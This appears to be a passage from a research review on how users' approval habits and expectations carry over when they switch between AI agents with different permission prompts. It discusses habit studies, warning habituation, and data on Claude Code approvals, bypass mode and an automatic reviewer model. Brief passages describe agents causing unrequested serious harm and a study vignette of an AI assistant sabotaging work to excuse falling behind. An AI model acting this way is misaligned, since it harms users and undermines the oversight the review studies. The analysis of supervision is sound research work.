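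A change of context should make the habit easier to break. Neal and colleagues describe students who had strong habits of exercising or reading a newspaper when they moved to a new university. They kept up a habit regardless of their intentions if its setting had changed little, but only if they intended to when the setting had changed. A new agent that looks different might likewise make the office manager think before she clicks.

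Whether a different design would help depends on which feature of the agent triggers the user's habit. If the trigger is the look of the window, a different design should help. But if it is giving an instruction and then seeing the work stop, the user would have the same experience with any agent that asks for approval.

Wood and Neal acknowledge that researchers had not yet shown that a simple link between context and response can start an action, rather than change how someone performs one already under way. That gap matters less for approval prompts than for most behaviour, because a prompt requires the user to do something and the habit only has to determine which button they press. Rewards may also strengthen the habit, since clicking "allow" lets the work continue.

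### Predictions for four switches

In this table, "fewer prompts" means that the new agent, like agent B, takes some actions that the old agent asked about without asking first.

| New agent | Shared rules | Osgood's surface | Capture and mode errors | Context-triggered habit | Disagreement | Do errors fade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks the same, asks about the same actions | Nearly all skills carry over, including hasty approval | Greatest benefit | Few new errors | Habit continues | Little | Hasty approval persists |
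| Looks the same, fewer prompts | Most skills help, but the approval rule can misfire | Greatest interference | Both kinds likely | Habit continues despite new intentions | How long errors last | Quickly if the user notices them and forms new rules; slowly if they are habits |
| Looks different, asks about the same actions | Large benefit if the goals and steps match | Smaller benefit | Few errors about permissions | Habit weakens and the user may read more | How much skill carries over | Early fumbling fades, but hasty approval may return |
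| Looks different, fewer prompts | The approval rule can still misfire | Little interference | Capture possible, mode errors unlikely | Little intrusion, unless the old trigger is still there | Whether a different look protects the user | Capture errors fade as the new routine strengthens, but may persist if the user keeps both agents |

The theories all predict that the riskiest switch is to an agent that looks the same but asks for approval less often. Their predictions differ most for an agent that looks different and asks less often. An experiment could test between them by giving everyone the same change in permissions and varying only how the new agent looks. If a different look reduced wrong approvals, that would support Osgood's theory and Wood and Neal's. If it made no difference, that would support the shared-rules theory. It would also support the idea that the prompt itself triggers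 the habit, unless the experiment also varied how the prompts looked.

Even an agent that looks and asks exactly like agent A could produce negative transfer at first. A newcomer may read the first few prompts carefully, while the office manager may approve something harmful by reflex on the first day. The newcomer may well develop the same reflex later, which would end the difference between them.

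How long habitual errors last may depend on how much practice the new agent provides. After 50 jobs with agent A, at 200 prompts per job, the office manager would have answered 10,000 prompts. Agent B shows only five per job, so she would need 2,000 jobs to answer as many. She may break the habit after far fewer prompts, but she gets few chances to practise a new response when prompts are rare.

A user's false belief that agent B asks before deleting things can disappear much faster, because she may learn otherwise from losing one file. But if agent B deletes only drafts that nobody needs, she may never find out she was wrong.

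### Approving a prompt and supervising an agent

These theories apply better to the office manager's approval of prompts than to the rest of her work supervising an agent. Approving a prompt is a short response that she repeats many times to much the same cue, which is close to what Osgood, and Wood and Neal, had in mind. She also writes instructions, decides when to check the work and recovers from errors, and these tasks vary from job to job. Neal and colleagues regard that sort of flexibility as a sign that goals rather than habits guide the action.

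Osgood saw that his laws were hard to apply outside the laboratory. He asked where the similarities would lie for a student learning French and Spanish at the same time. It is also hard to say how similar two agents are, since they may share a chat window and a vocabulary but differ in how they plan their work and when they stop.

The shared-rules theory handles varied work better because its rules can include goals. One such rule might be to give a rough instruction and correct it when the prompts arrive. If a user followed this rule with agent B, Reason would call it a rule-based mistake, which means applying a normally good rule where it doesn't hold. His example is a family doctor who, during a flu epidemic, fails to recognise that a feverish child has meningitis.

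To test this, researchers would need to list the rules before observing any errors. Taatgen notes that Singley and Anderson could base their rules on an existing analysis of text editing. Nobody appears to have produced a comparable analysis of supervising an agent, and without one, researchers could easily invent a rule to explain each error afterwards.

Some parts of supervision could still be habitual. Someone may send an agent an instruction and then switch to another window dozens of times a week. On Wood and Neal's theory, sending the instruction could become the trigger for looking away. The office manager might therefore have failed to check the list of drafts partly out of habit, and not just because of a false belief.

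Habit theories are least useful for predicting whether a user will grant an agent access to a folder or an account. A user may make that decision only once for each agent, so there is little repetition to form a habit. The decision probably depends more on what the user believes about the new agent and how much they trust it.

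## Experiments on old habits in changed settings

Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on approval prompts. But researchers have put people with well-practised habits into situations where those habits no longer fit, in experiments with a laundry product, keyboards, cinema popcorn and security warnings. Some of the results are relevant to how the office manager might forget to check agent B's work, and others to how she might approve its prompts.

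### Products people meant to use

In *Habit slips*, Labrecque, Wood and colleagues (2016) asked 150 people in the United States to name two products they had bought in the previous six months: one they used regularly, and one they had meant to use regularly but rarely did. For 25% of the neglected products, buyers chose falling back on an old habit as the reason. For another 27%, they said the product was difficult to use or they had never really learned to use it.

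These are people's own explanations and may understate the role of habit. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood et al., 2021) describes a week-long study in which habit and tiredness had similar effects on when people drank coffee, but the drinkers attributed their coffee drinking mainly to tiredness.

Labrecque and colleagues then gave 70 students a free bottle of fabric refresher and asked them to use it for four weeks on clothes they had worn and wanted to wear again. Twenty students received only that instruction. Another 20 also wrote down when, where and how they would use the product. The remaining 30 wrote down the situations in which they would normally wash or rewear something, and planned to stop at that point and use the refresher instead.

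Over four weeks, the students who tied the refresher to their old routine used it 13.28 times on average, compared with 11.17 times for those with no plan and 11.05 for those with an ordinary plan. Tying the refresher to the routine therefore added about two uses, and an ordinary plan did not increase use.

Inattention seems to have mattered too. Before the trial, the students rated on a five-point scale how much thought they gave to washing or rewearing clothes. In the two groups that had not tied the refresher to their routine, each extra point was associated with almost three more uses, a result just short of conventional statistical significance. In the group that had tied it to their routine, the ratings didn't reliably predict use, and even students who gave their laundry little thought used the refresher often. The researchers didn't vary how much attention students paid, though, so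 the more thoughtful students may have differed in other ways.

The evidence that habit was the cause is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If old laundry habits got in the way, students with the strongest habits should have used the refresher least. But the correlation between habit strength and use was only −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. That may be because nearly three-quarters of the students had strong habits, which left little variation to measure. Students who intended more firmly to use the refresher also used it more (a correlation of 0.38), so motivation played some part. The researchers also inferred slips from the students' weekly reports of how often they used the refresher, rather than observing them directly.

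Nothing reminded the students to reach for the bottle, so the experiment is closer to the office manager having to remember to check the list of drafts than to her answering an approval prompt. It gives some support to the prediction that she will sometimes forget even though she means to check, particularly when she is thinking about other work. It provides little evidence of how often she will forget, because forgetting to use fabric refresher does no harm, and someone who has already lost a client's file would presumably try harder to remember.

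### Familiar controls that do something else

Osgood's surface predicts the most interference when a familiar control needs a different response. Text editors are a good test because two editors can look almost identical while the same keys do different things. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports an experiment with two screen editors that differed only in the structure of their commands. In one, the user gave the action first and then the text to act on, and the other reversed this order. The results supported a model that explains the large benefits of experience with a similar editor.

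Singley and Anderson also experimented with text editors, including one whose commands they had deliberately rearranged. *Negative Transfer in the Learning of Typing Tasks* (Kershaw, 2006) reports that their participants were performing better than baseline after two days of practice, but Kershaw summarizes the work only briefly and doesn't say which editor this refers to. If it was the rearranged one, even deliberately conflicting commands did no lasting harm to performance.

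In her own experiment, Kershaw found a slowdown that lasted longer. She had 102 students type lists of words for an hour a day. They used an ordinary keyboard on the first day, and for the next three days she swapped R with O and F with Y. On the first day with the swapped keys, the students took about a second longer than before to type one of the four moved letters correctly. On the third, they were still 0.4 seconds slower.

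However, Kershaw compared the students with their own earlier speed, not with beginners. Someone who had never typed would have had to hunt for every letter, so knowing the old layout may still have helped the students a lot. The change slowed the students down, but it may not count as negative transfer.

Her most worrying finding for users of agents is that skilled typists hit the wrong key of a swapped pair more often than unskilled typists did. By analogy, people who have approved the most prompts might be the most likely to approve one they should reject. A typist sees a wrong letter almost at once, but the office manager might not discover for weeks that she let an agent overwrite the wrong archive, so she would have fewer chances to correct the habit.

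Many people switch back and forth, like the programmer with one set of permissions at home and another at work. In *Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces*, Raissi, Dimara and colleagues (2020) had 54 people tap symbols on a tablet, in a grid that stood in for a keyboard. Two groups alternated about every ten minutes between the original grid and one in which either four or eight of the 18 symbols had moved. A third group used only the original grid and rested in between.

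When the alternating groups first returned to the original grid, they were 52 and 95 milliseconds slower per tap than when they had left it. The resting group was 37 milliseconds faster. A practised tap took roughly 0.9 seconds, so the slowdown was noticeable but small, and the researchers found no effect on errors. Tiredness may explain part of the slowdown, since only one group had rested. But it can't easily explain why the delay was longer for symbols that had moved (174 milliseconds) than for those that had stayed in place (59 milliseconds).

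The delay shrank with a second round of alternation. Switching repeatedly between the same two agents may therefore get easier, even if each additional agent adds interference, as Underwood's experiments with word lists suggested.

Raissi and colleagues also describe a 1988 study in which Walker and Olson taught people the keyboard shortcuts of two text editors. Knowing the first set had no measurable effect on learning the second, but learning the second made people worse at remembering the first. Participants wrote the shortcuts on paper, so the study tested their memory rather than their typing habits.

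Conflicting controls slowed people by an average of a second or less per action, and much of what they already knew still helped. This is evidence against the assumption that such conflicts are very damaging. But average delays are a poor measure of rare, serious errors. Some of the people Raissi and colleagues interviewed recalled disasters with shortcuts, such as pressing Ctrl+Q, which quits a program, when they meant to press Ctrl+A, which selects everything.

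Another interviewee's experience fits the prediction that the riskiest switch is between agents that look the same. He used a French keyboard layout at home and an English one at work, and said that changing between them felt like switching modes. He would make one error and then adjust. He made many more errors when changing between two almost identical phone keyboards, and had no sense of switching modes. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates well what a silent change of default might feel like.

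### Right answers that come late

People can keep a habit even when their choices don't show it. In three studies by De Houwer and colleagues, people learned to press a left or right key for pictures of fruit to earn points. The researchers then told them that the other key would now earn the points. People switched keys, and De Houwer and colleagues concluded that goals had guided their responses all along.

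Wood et al. obtained the response times, which the original paper had not reported, and found that people were slower on the items designed to produce strong habits. The extra delay in their model works out as

delay = 2 × (103.54 − 2.84t) milliseconds,

where t is the number of trials since the rule changed. The factor of two is there because the analysis coded the two kinds of item as +1 and −1. The delay is about 200 milliseconds on the first trial and about 3 milliseconds on the 36th, which was the last. Wood et al. argue that people first had to suppress the old response, and that this became easier with practice.

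Suppression is a plausible explanation, but the reanalysis compares response times only after the change, so the habit items may simply have been harder. Wood et al. point out that the comparison could also understate the effect, because people had practised all the items extensively and some of the comparison items may have become habits too. They also take one side in a dispute about whether habits depend on goals, and they acknowledge that other researchers have failed to produce stubborn habits in people through extra training.

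Time pressure may bring a suppressed habit back. In another experiment that Wood et al. describe, people practised pressing particular keys for Phoenician letters and then learned new keys for the same letters. They reverted to the old keys when they had to answer very quickly, but used the new ones when they had more time.

A fruit picture whose rewarded key has changed is like a prompt that the office manager used to allow and should now refuse. The experiments suggest that she could refuse it if she took her time but is more likely to allow it when she is hurrying. If 36 trials were enough for her as well, she would reach that number after about seven jobs with agent B, at five prompts per job.

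That is probably too optimistic. The participants had formed their habits during the experiment, whereas hers took months to form. They also knew which key was now correct for each picture. She should still approve most of agent B's prompts, so she can't just replace "click Allow" with "click Refuse" and has to read each one.

### Stale popcorn and the other hand

The theory of context-triggered habits predicts that a new setting or a new way of performing the action will weaken the old response. Wood et al. summarise two relevant popcorn experiments. In the first, 98 people watched film trailers in a campus cinema and 60 watched music videos in a meeting room. Each received a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old.

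In the cinema, people who seldom ate popcorn there ate 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale than when it was fresh. People with strong popcorn habits ate about 63% of the box either way, even though they disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else. In the meeting room, people with equally strong habits ate 23 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale.

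The second experiment took place entirely in the cinema, with 89 people. Half of them got a box with a handle that made them eat with the hand they didn't normally use. As in the first experiment, people with strong habits who used their usual hand ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh. Those who used the other hand ate 13 points less of the stale popcorn, although this difference was just short of statistical significance.

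In these experiments, the stale popcorn stands for a request that the office manager ought to refuse. The meeting room stands for an agent with an unfamiliar window, and eating with the other hand stands for an unfamiliar way of answering, such as typing a file's name instead of clicking a button. The results support the prediction that either change would weaken her reflex. The evidence for the setting is less clear, because the researchers recruited people at the cinema for one setting and through flyers for the other, so the two groups differed in more than the room.

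The comparison also has a limit. Once the habit is broken, people can stop eating stale popcorn because anyone can taste that it's stale. The office manager has to read a request and understand which archive it concerns before she can tell that it's harmful. A new design might get her to pause but still leave her unable to judge the request.

Wood et al. also cite some evidence from a real software change. After Facebook altered its platform in 2008, frequent users posted less often, while occasional users posted more. Wood et al. attribute the drop to disrupted habits. If they are right, a redesign can disrupt the habits of the most experienced users, which would be useful when their main habit is approving things without reading them.

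### When people stop noticing a message they have never seen

Habituation means paying less attention to a message after seeing it repeatedly. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings that people are seeing for the first time. Of these experiments, it comes closest to the office manager's hasty approval of the archive prompt.

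In one experiment, 600 people were recruited online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. At one point, a message copied from Firefox appeared instead, apparently triggered by the website the picture came from. Some people saw this message after their first picture, before any notification. Others saw it after their fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notifications.

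Each person saw either one of four browser messages, which ranged from very similar to the notification to quite different from it, or a picture of a yellow duck. The picture was a check for tiredness, since tired people should respond differently to any message. The percentages below are calculated from the odds that Vance and colleagues report.

| Message | Clicked through, no notifications before | Clicked through, after 14 notifications | Change in response time |
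|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the user's location (most similar) | 25% | 46% | About 1.1 seconds faster |
| Request to install a browser extension (next most similar) | 25% | 39% | About 0.7 seconds faster |
| Offer to save a program file (dissimilar) | 3% | 3% | About 0.5 seconds faster |
| Offer to open a spreadsheet containing macros (dissimilar) | 13% | 8% | No clear change |
| Yellow duck | Not applicable | Not applicable | No clear change |

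The odds of clicking through the location request rose by a factor of 2.6, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for the extension request, where the odds rose by a factor of 1.95. That increase is significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction.

Vance and colleagues conclude that habituation spreads further when messages look more alike, but their data do not fully establish this. So few people clicked through the offer to save a program that the experiment could easily have missed a change. People also answered that message about half a second faster after the notifications. Vance and colleagues treat this as no change, although the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.021). Some habituation may therefore have spread to a message that looked quite different.

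The duck makes tiredness an unlikely explanation. The researchers acknowledge that people may instead have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. Whichever explanation is right, the office manager could still overwrite the archive.

Unlike Kershaw's typing experiment, this one compares experienced people with newcomers. People who had dismissed 14 notifications were more likely to accept the location request than people who had seen none. The earlier experience made them less cautious, which is negative transfer in the full sense.

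The effect is unlikely to be the same size for agents. The participants had ten seconds to sort each picture and believed that errors would reduce their pay, which encouraged haste. The notifications also gave them nothing to decide, while the office manager could at least refuse when agent A prompted her. On the other hand, the participants practiced on only 14 notifications in about five minutes, whereas she may have answered thousands of prompts over several months.

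A follow-up, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment. It finds that habituation spread less when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different kind of response. It also argues that the spread happens unconsciously, so it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification. If so, the office manager's hasty approval could be a slip rather than a mistake.

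## Experiments on expectations carried between AI systems and tasks

The office manager's other error is waiting for agent B to ask before it deletes the drafts, because she falsely believes it will. Researchers have studied somewhat similar beliefs, such as beliefs about how often an AI system will be right or how likely it is to misbehave. People seem to carry these beliefs to new tasks and systems, usually in a weakened form.

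### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people in the United States do three tasks with what looked like a single AI assistant. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, for a total of 7,200 rounds across all participants, and the order of the tasks varied from person to person.

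Before each task, people estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next answer right. In each round, they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer for them. They then saw the correct answer and gave a new estimate.

The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. Their version treats a starting belief as if it rested on n imagined earlier rounds. After real round number t, the belief should change by

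(outcome − previous belief) / (n + t),

where the outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong. A large n describes someone who is hard to budge. To estimate n for each person, the researchers asked beforehand what the person would believe if the next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong.

If someone starts at 70%, with n equal to 10, and the assistant gets its first answer wrong, the belief should fall by 0.70/11, or 6.4 points, to about 64%. In the experiment, people moved only about half as far as the rule required (between 47% and 52%, depending on how strictly the researchers screened the hypothetical answers), so this person would end up near 67%.

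Since n came from people's own answers, they updated about half as much as they had implied they would. Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, because people's answers to hypothetical questions are rough, and errors in n would tend to pull the estimated rate below 100% even if everyone updated perfectly.

People also carried beliefs over from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher than another person's started the next task about 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 points higher in a simpler one.

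### The effect of 30 extra points of confidence

Suppose two people finish the picture task, and one is 30 points more confident in the assistant than the other. The two analyses give carry-over rates of 0.296 and 0.432, so that person would be between 9 and 13 points more confident at the start of the next task.

If both then see the same ten answers, the gap should shrink. If n is 10, Bayes' rule would halve it, to between 4.5 and 6.5 points. People who update at half that rate would close only a quarter of it, leaving them about 7 to 10 points apart.

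A gap of this size has a modest effect on what people do. The relationship that Biswas and colleagues found between belief and delegation implies that someone who would otherwise let the assistant answer half the time would do so about 54% to 56% of the time if their starting belief were 9 to 13 points higher.

Even these figures may overstate the influence of the earlier task, because some people are more optimistic about AI throughout. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. The researchers checked that AI literacy and a taste for hard thinking didn't explain the carry-over, but they didn't check general trust. When they compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over rate fell to 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

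That last comparison probably errs in the other direction. Each person changed tasks only twice, and their belief at the end of the second task depended partly on their belief at the start of it, which tends to lower the estimate.

The random task order allows a better test because chance decided which task people had just finished. For each extra point of accuracy in the previous task, people's starting expectation for the next one was 0.088 points higher. Someone who had just seen the assistant get 90% right would start about 5 points higher (margin of error roughly 3 to 8) than someone who had just seen it get 30% right. This is compatible with the main analysis if the two people's beliefs were about 18 points apart when they finished their tasks, which is plausible given how slowly people updated.

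The earlier task seems to have changed what people expected from the next one, but only by a few points, even after a very large difference in accuracy.

### When carry-over is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, because people thought they were using the same assistant throughout, and a system that does one task well may also do others well.

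How much should carry over depends on how closely accuracy on one task tracks accuracy on another. If r is the correlation between them, and accuracy varies equally on both tasks, a sensible starting estimate is

average + r × (accuracy on the old task − average).

If the average is 60%, the correlation between the two tasks is 0.3 and the old task is at 90%, the estimate for the new task is 69%. A sensible person who thinks the correlation is 0.3 would therefore carry over 3 of every 10 points above the average.

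In this experiment, that policy happened to mislead people. The assistant scored 90% on one task, 60% on another and 30% on the third, so the other two tasks averaged 45% after the 90% task and 75% after the 30% task. Participants could not have known this, so the result shows that carry-over made their estimates worse, but not that they were being unreasonable.

People may also misjudge the correlation because they base it on their experience of other people. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study that found this in laboratory experiments. People inferred too much from an AI system's failures at tasks humans find easy and from its successes at tasks humans find hard. Someone who watches an agent write an excellent contract may trust it to tidy a folder, since a person who can write one can nearly always tidy a folder too.

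The same reasoning applies to permissions. If most agents asked before deleting files, the office manager would be right to expect a new one to ask. But agents differ so much in when they ask that her experience with agent A is weak evidence of what agent B will do. Even if there were an 80% chance that agent B would ask, a 20% chance of losing a client's files would easily justify spending a minute checking the settings.

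### From one system to another

Biswas and colleagues changed the task but kept the same assistant. Other researchers have come closer to studying a switch between agents by testing whether one system's failures affect people's views of other systems.

Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, used a survey-based experiment to study whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, it did, apparently because people lost confidence in what humans and AI could achieve together. The summary supports the existence of carry-over between systems but gives no effect size.

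Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found a similar pattern in a larger project, *Algorithmic Transference*, which ran 13 studies with 3,724 people on the use of AI in government, for example to allocate benefits. People generalised more broadly from an AI system's failure than from a human official's. The researchers suggest this is because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. If so, the office manager may think of agents A and B simply as "AI" rather than as separate products with separate rules.

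*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) examined misconduct rather than poor performance. In the first experiment, 720 people read about an assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software at work to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the standard procedure. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general rather than just assistants.

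People then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and the group it belonged to were to act immorally in various ways. One item was whether the assistant would do something illegal even if an authority figure told it not to, which is fairly close to the subject of permissions. The table gives average ratings for all the items on immoral behaviour.

| Assistant in the story | Rating of the assistant: ordinary story → misconduct | Group | Rating of the group: ordinary story → misconduct |
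|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2.63 → 4.53 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 → 3.93 |
| Human | 2.67 → 5.30 | Human assistants | 2.67 → 3.49 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 → 5.17 | AIs in general | 2.51 → 3.61 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 → 5.58 | Humans in general | 4.05 → 4.15 |

The effect on chatbots as a group was 63% as large as the effect on the chatbot in the story, and the effect on AIs in general was 39% as large as the effect on Ezal. These shares are large for a story about a single invented assistant. In the first experiment, the difference between the spillover to chatbots and to human assistants could have been due to chance. In the second, people generalised from one AI to all AIs but not from one human to all humans.

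Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and say that people judge AIs more harshly. But participants who read about the AI's misconduct still gave AIs in general a lower rating for likely immoral behavior (3.61) than participants who read either story about the human Ezal gave humans. Participants had a lower opinion of humans to begin with, and reading about one person's misconduct did little to change it.

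These experiments also mostly show bad experiences making people warier, whereas the office manager's problem is that months of trouble-free work with agent A might make her too relaxed about agent B. That is the more serious risk, because it could lead to deleted files, while wariness might keep someone from using a good agent. The evidence that good experiences carry over comes mainly from Biswas and colleagues, who found only a small effect. People in Manoli and colleagues' experiments only read a story and filled in a questionnaire, and their answers may not predict how closely they would watch a real agent.

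### When autonomy itself changes

Two experiments did vary how much an AI system could do by itself. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) put 50 people in a computer game where they sorted books and documents together with a simulated robot. When the robot ran out of work or noticed something more urgent, its response depended on its level of autonomy:

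- With no autonomy, it stopped or carried on as before.
- With low autonomy, it asked the person what to do.
- With moderate autonomy, it suggested an action and waited for the person to agree.
- With high autonomy, it acted and told the person afterwards.

A fifth version of the robot moved between these levels. For example, it fetched a label itself when it was confident about the colour and asked otherwise. Ten people played with each version for three rounds of eight minutes.

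Teams with the adaptive robot averaged 220 points, compared with 197 to 211 for the fixed levels. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with ten people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

Players reacted to only 27% of the low-autonomy robot's questions, and some said they had missed messages because they were busy with their own part of the job. An agent that asks often may therefore protect users less than its settings suggest, even before they switch agents.

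A player could get used to the adaptive robot answering the doorbell and then fail to notice when it asked the player to answer instead. The study counted how many deliveries each team accepted but didn't report whether players missed more of them just after the robot changed level. Players also had few chances to make a serious error. A player who got the wrong label, for example, could use it for another document or ask for a new one.

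The experiment also switched most players from one kind of robot to another, though its designers don't seem to have intended this as a test. In the practice rounds, every player's robot acted only on command and sent no messages. In the real game, 40 of the 50 players had a robot that took more initiative. Some of these players may have kept giving unnecessary commands or overlooked messages they had not learned to expect. But nobody practised with a more independent robot, so there is no group to compare these players with.

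In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) let people change how they shared control with an AI. Eight members of a chess club each played a game with an AI partner of intermediate strength. On every turn, the player either chose which type of piece to move and let the partner choose the move, or let the partner choose the type of piece and then chose the move. The researchers left out turns where the choice hardly mattered. Of the remaining 381 choices, 133 were switches.

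Moves made just after a switch were slightly worse. They lost an average of 42.8 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), compared with 33.2 when the player had kept the same arrangement. The difference is statistically significant by the usual test, although that test treats turns by the same eight players as independent.

Switching may not have caused the worse moves. Players tended to switch in more precarious positions, where good moves are harder to find. Some said they let the partner choose the piece when they were unsure what to do, and that uncertainty could lead to both a switch and a poor move.

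The chess study therefore measured performance after a change of control, which the sorting game did not. But it can't show the effect of a wrong expectation, because each player had just chosen the arrangement and, unlike the office manager, knew who would do what.

Before playing, people said which role they would prefer with partners of different strengths. A minor result was that only three of the eight then behaved as they had said. Surveys of how much control people want from an agent may therefore be a poor guide to how they will use it.

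### The belief nobody has tested

These experiments measured beliefs about accuracy and conduct, or how people like to share control. None measured when people expect an AI system to stop for permission. Someone can be wrong about that even if they are right about everything the experiments measured.

Searches of the research literature up to early December 2026 found no direct test of that belief, either after users switch agents or after one agent's default changes.

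Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Half the participants could practise on filing jobs with agent A while the other half did the same jobs by hand, and then everyone would use agent B. Before agent B started, the researchers would have participants estimate how likely it was to seek permission before deleting a file, much as Biswas and colleagues asked about accuracy. The job would include one harmful deletion that agent B makes without asking and one that it asks about. The researchers would record who checked the files beforehand and who approved the harmful request.

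Researchers would need to ask only some of the participants the question about deletion, because it could prompt people to check the settings. With about 140 people in each half, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% in the share who miss a harmful deletion. That is only slightly more than Biswas and colleagues recruited.

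## Usage records and surveys of how people approve agent actions

No one has measured when people expect an agent to ask for permission, but there are records of how they respond when it does. Claude Code users accept 97% of its approval prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. When Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole job, they reject 39% of the plans.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 100 is dangerous and a careful user stops 80% of the dangerous ones, she still approves 99.2% of all requests, while someone who reads nothing approves 100%. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

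The contrast with plans is more informative. Their 39% rejection rate shows that users will read a proposal and object to it, at least when it describes the whole job. An approval prompt usually shows one command, often the latest of dozens. The rate doesn't measure how alert people are to danger, because someone who rejects a plan may just want a different approach.

### Prompts that people switch off

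Many users also reduce how often they are asked for approval. In Claude Code, they can write rules that let certain shell commands run without approval. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, including deleting files. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule.

Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It's unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with rules. If they are of all users, almost half had let Claude Code run nearly any command. If they are only of those with rules, about a quarter of all users had.

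Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either used bypass mode, which removes almost all prompts, or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Old permission rules can surprise a user who changes modes. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it. Someone might switch to Manual to supervise a delicate job and get fewer prompts than she expects, because she has forgotten a rule she wrote months ago that lets any Python program run.

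### One dangerous command among the prompts

Approval rates don't show how often people catch a dangerous request, so Anthropic tested this. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

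Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through.

Testers rarely caught what the automatic reviewer missed, refusing only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If this holds in real work, asking users to double-check the reviewer's decisions would add little protection.

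Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A growing habit of approving could explain this decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when the command would appear. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts, they may account for some of the decline. Tiredness may also account for some, and Anthropic describes no check for it like the duck in Vance and colleagues' experiment.

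The artificial setting makes 13.6% a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous actions in their own work. The testers had no files or customers of their own at risk, and they may have correctly assumed that approving a prompt could do no harm. They may also have wanted to finish a paid task quickly. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. These objections apply less to the decline within sessions, because the stakes were equally artificial throughout. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default.

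Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. But approving actions one by one evidently didn't prevent all serious harm.

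People may stop a larger share of dangerous requests when such requests are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and stopped the other 45%. That is over three times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped them, although the studies also differed in many other ways.

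Some of those unsafe requests also looked harmless. In one scenario, an agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient, but has built the file from data that the user said not to share. Someone could read every word of a short prompt and still approve the request. Hossain and colleagues expect inattention to become the main danger when unsafe requests are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how common such requests are.

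### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's testers worked for a single session, but the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined longer use through records of Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. New users let every action run without approval in about 20% of their sessions. That share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

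Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions behind them. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that people begin by approving each action and later let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but interruptions may have risen partly because they replaced refusals. Users who aren't prompted before each action can't stop the agent by saying no, so they have to interrupt it. People who prefer close control may also have given up on Claude Code before reaching 750 sessions. The default at the time was to ask about each action, so some new users may have wanted fewer prompts but not yet found the setting.

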